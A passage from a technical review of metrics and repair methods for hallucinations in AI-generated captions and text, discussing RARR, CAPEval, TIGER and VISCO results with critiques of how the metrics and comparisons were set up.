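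*RARR*, the 2022 system for correcting text against web sources, came with a pair of measures for exactly this trade-off. Attribution is the share of sentences in the repaired text that the evidence fully supports. Preservation compares the repaired text $y$ with the draft $x$:

$$
\text{Preservation}=\text{intent}\times\max\left(1-\frac{\text{Lev}(x,y)}{\text{length}(x)},\,0\right).
$$

Here "intent" is 1 if annotators judge that the edit completely preserved the draft's purpose, and 0 otherwise. $\text{Lev}$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The combined score is the harmonic mean of attribution and preservation.

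Attribution alone is easy to game. An editor could replace the draft with any document it had retrieved, and the document would support every sentence. EFEC, an earlier editor, did something similar by often reducing a passage to one sentence. These are the results on factual answers written by PaLM, a Google language model:

| Editor | Attribution, before → after | Preservation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
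| EFEC | 35.4% → 48.3% | 10.4% | 17.1% |
| RARR | 35.4% → 43.4% | 83.1% | 57.0% |

EFEC scored highest on attribution but kept very little of PaLM's text. Such heavy rewriting wasn't necessary. When RARR's developers edited 30 passages by hand until the evidence supported everything in them, preservation was still 88%.

These measures work on the running example, with the photo as the evidence. The deletion and the replacement both have an attribution score of 1. Assuming annotators judge that both repairs keep the original intent, their preservation scores are 0.54 and 0.57, respectively, and their combined scores are 0.70 and 0.72. The free rewrite scores 0 because its only sentence includes two unsupported claims.

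That order is sensible, but the individual scores are less so. The free rewrite gets the same score as the untouched draft, although it removed four errors. The replacement made every necessary correction but still lost 43% of its preservation score, because the false clause about the dog takes up 36 of the draft's 92 characters. Edit distance also ignores whether a change was right. Changing "red" to "blue" takes four character edits, the same as changing "three" to "two". Counting the true claims that remain after the repair avoids both problems.

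### How much of the image the text describes

Coverage measures compare a caption with the image instead of with the draft. The simplest is the share of annotated objects that the caption mentions, which *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) reports alongside hallucination rates. Describing colours, numbers or relations does not raise this score.

A more detailed benchmark comes from Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *CAPEval*. They collected 300 images, had people write long captions for them, and turned each caption into a checklist of single facts. A language model reads the caption under test, without the image, and marks each fact on the checklist as correct, wrong or not mentioned. If $n_c$, $n_w$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of facts with these labels, then

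$$
\text{coverage}=\frac{n_c+n_w}{n_c+n_w+n_0},\qquad
\text{precision}=\frac{n_c}{n_c+n_w}.
$$

Suppose the checklist for the example photo has six facts: there is a man, his shirt is red, he is holding a coffee, he is beside trucks, there are two trucks, and they are white.

| | Draft | Deletion | Replacement | Free rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 83% | 67% | 83% | 100% |
| Precision | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

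The free rewrite gets a perfect score because "steaming" and "delivery" aren't on the checklist. The dog isn't on it either, so the draft loses precision only for the third truck. Liu and colleagues describe precision as the accuracy of all the claims in a caption, but the formula covers only claims about facts on the checklist. CAPEval can therefore show what a repair lost, but not most of what it invented.

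*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) warns against a similar misuse of coverage scores. If a judge reports that a caption doesn't mention an object, that is an omission, not a hallucination. Treating such a score as a hallucination measure would favour models that write more. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) counts the two failures separately on 160 images. A claim is a hallucination if the image contradicts it, and an important fact in the human caption is missing if the model's caption leaves it out. The separate counts show whether a model has become more accurate or just more cautious.

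Whether low coverage or low precision matters more depends on what the text is for. Liu and colleagues trained vision-language models and image generators on captions from ten models. The vision-language models did better with higher-coverage captions, while the image generators did better with higher-precision captions. Coverage and precision have a correlation of about 0.81 across the ten captioning models in the published figures, so this small sample can't separate their effects very reliably.

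Repair can worsen the trade-off without any sign of it in the error rate. *ReflectCAP* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested CapMAS, the system that rewrites captions from lists of facts and non-facts. The paper measured precision as the share of claims that a judge found true, and coverage as the share of questions about the photo that could be answered from the caption. A separate test compared the captions with those of three reference models and gave an overall preference score from −100 to 100.

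| Model | Precision | Coverage | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.9% → 83.1% | 62.6% → 57.2% | 21.2 → −14.7 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 64.1% → 72.2% | 54.9% → 53.3% | −54.3 → −46.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 72.5% → 78.6% | 57.8% → 57.5% | −24.0 → −15.0 |

Precision rose for all three models. For the two InternVL models, the repair reduced coverage only a little and made the captions more appealing overall. GPT-4.1-nano lost more in coverage than it gained in precision, and its preference score dropped by 35.9 points.

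Combining precision and coverage into an F1 score can hide the effect of a repair. GPT-4.1-mini's F1 was 75.1 both before and after repair, even though its precision rose from 83.6% to 84.2%.

### TIGER's results and what they cost

Zhao and colleagues ran their main tests on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with 1,000 COCO photos and three random seeds. The numbers after ± are standard deviations:

| Method | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | BERTScore |
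|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 7.0% ± 0.8 | 6.9% ± 0.6 | 0.588 |
| Woodpecker's procedure | 10.0% ± 0.9 | 6.7% ± 1.4 | 0.616 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 6.0% ± 0.7 | 4.5% ± 0.4 | 0.610 |
| DeGF | 6.0% ± 0.8 | 3.3% ± 0.3 | 0.594 |
| Best of three, chosen by VisualPRM | 6.0% ± 0.8 | 3.1% ± 0.4 | 0.616 |
| TIGER | 5.0% ± 0.7 | 3.5% ± 0.5 | 0.643 |

(DeGF generates an image from the draft, then favours words that fit the real photo better than the generated one.)

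TIGER roughly halved CHAIR-i, a much larger change than the variation between runs. Two simpler methods scored slightly better, but the differences are within that variation. TIGER had the lowest CHAIR-s, but only by one percentage point compared with three other methods. All the CHAIR-s values in this comparison are whole percentages, which would be unlikely for unrounded averages over three runs of 1,000 photos. If Zhao and colleagues rounded them, the actual drop, reported as 7.0% to 5.0%, could be anything from one to three points.

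The results on GPT-5.5 are stronger. TIGER reduced CHAIR-s from 12.0% ± 1.0 to 5.0% ± 0.7, and CHAIR-i from 7.0% to 3.0%. Woodpecker's procedure, the next best, reached 8.0% and 5.0%. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, however, TIGER's CHAIR-s of 1.0% was practically the same as Woodpecker's 1.1%.

These numbers are useful for comparing methods within the study, but not for comparing models or papers. Before repair, GPT-5.5's CHAIR-s was twice that of the much older LLaVA-1.5 (12.0% against 6.0%). This may be because GPT-5.5 mentions more objects, and is unlikely to mean that it recognizes objects less accurately. In the tests of HaloProbe and REVERSE, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-s was about 50%. Differences in caption length and in whether CHAIR-s counts sentences or whole captions may explain part of that gap.

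Because BERTScore rose as CHAIR fell, Zhao and colleagues conclude that TIGER doesn't reduce hallucination by deleting useful content. But BERTScore can also rise when a caption loses true details. A coverage score for the same captions would show whether TIGER removed such details, but the main results don't include one.

Zhao and colleagues also reran all the competing methods themselves. Using the same models and photos makes the comparison more direct than copying published results would, but it also means that TIGER's developers set up its rivals. They ran Volcano without its trained weights and DeGF with a faster image generator than the original. The best-of-three method chose among only three candidates, while TIGER made 12 model calls, so a fairer test would give best-of-three more candidates. The team also reports DeGF results for the commercial models without explaining how they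 ran it there, even though DeGF needs the model's raw scores for every possible next token, which such services don't normally provide.

With five rounds of repair, TIGER takes 199.3 seconds per photo, about five times as long as writing a caption without repair. This is faster than Volcano (230.0 seconds) and Woodpecker (245.9 seconds). If CHAIR-s measures the share of captions that mention false objects, the extra 161 seconds per photo add up to about 2.2 hours of computing for each caption from which TIGER removes all false objects.

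Three rounds lower this to about 1.8 hours per cleared caption. The early-stopping version, which ends the repair when the average risk per claim falls by less than 0.02 two rounds in a row, needs about 2.3 hours. It takes almost as much time per photo as three fixed rounds but achieves only half the improvement in CHAIR-s.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest models in these repair tests, were already available in July 2026. The tests don't show whether repair helps models released since then as much. If a newer model makes fewer mistakes, a repair system has fewer errors to fix and more true claims it could damage.

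### Is detection or correction the weaker step?

A repair can fail because the verifier misidentifies the errors or because the editor corrects them badly. In *VISCO*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested the two steps separately. They collected 1,645 answers from vision-language models to questions about images, along with the models' step-by-step reasoning. Annotators marked each step as right or wrong and explained the errors. Other models then tried to correct the answers, using either the human critiques or their own.

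The score is called correction gain:

$$
\text{gain}=\frac{\text{wrong answers corrected}}{\text{all wrong answers}}-\frac{\text{right answers spoiled}}{\text{all right answers}}.
$$

Subtracting the spoiled answers prevents a model from scoring well by changing everything. But a positive gain doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. VISCO has 502 wrong answers and 1,143 right ones. A model that corrected 40% of the wrong answers and spoiled 20% of the right ones would have a gain of 20 points, but it would correct about 201 answers and spoil about 229. The same can happen in captions, where most claims are usually true.

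| Model | Gain with human critique | Gain with its own critique | Gain with its own critique and LookBack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 28.8 | 34.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.0 | 24.9 | 36.4 |
| InternVL2-26B | 59.3 | 6.0 | 14.4 |

These models could correct most errors when given a good critique, but they did far worse when they relied on their own, and several smaller models had negative gains. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding the errors is the bottleneck.

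One reason is that the models were biased toward judging inputs correct. LLaVA-1.6-34B, the most extreme case, judged only 5.7% of the inputs incorrect. After an error, the models also tended to mark later steps wrong even when those steps didn't depend on it. In a caption, this would be like rejecting the claim about the man's coffee because the number of trucks is wrong.

LookBack, the method in the last column, is close to claim-by-claim checking. It turns each reasoning step into short questions, answers them from the image, and then writes the critique. It increased the gain for all four models that Wu and colleagues tried it on, but the gains were still well below those from human critiques.

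The gap between human and model critiques somewhat overstates how good the models are at correction, because a human explanation often includes the right answer and the editor only has to copy it. Many verifiers reject a claim without giving the right answer. VISCO also tested models from 2024, and their task was to fix answers rather than edit captions.

The medical study by Masimov and colleagues, which used newer models on text, points to weaknesses in both the verifier and the editor. A perfect verifier would have prevented the false alarms that caused most of the harm, but it wouldn't have fixed the 21 of 59 hallucinations that the editor failed to correct fully.
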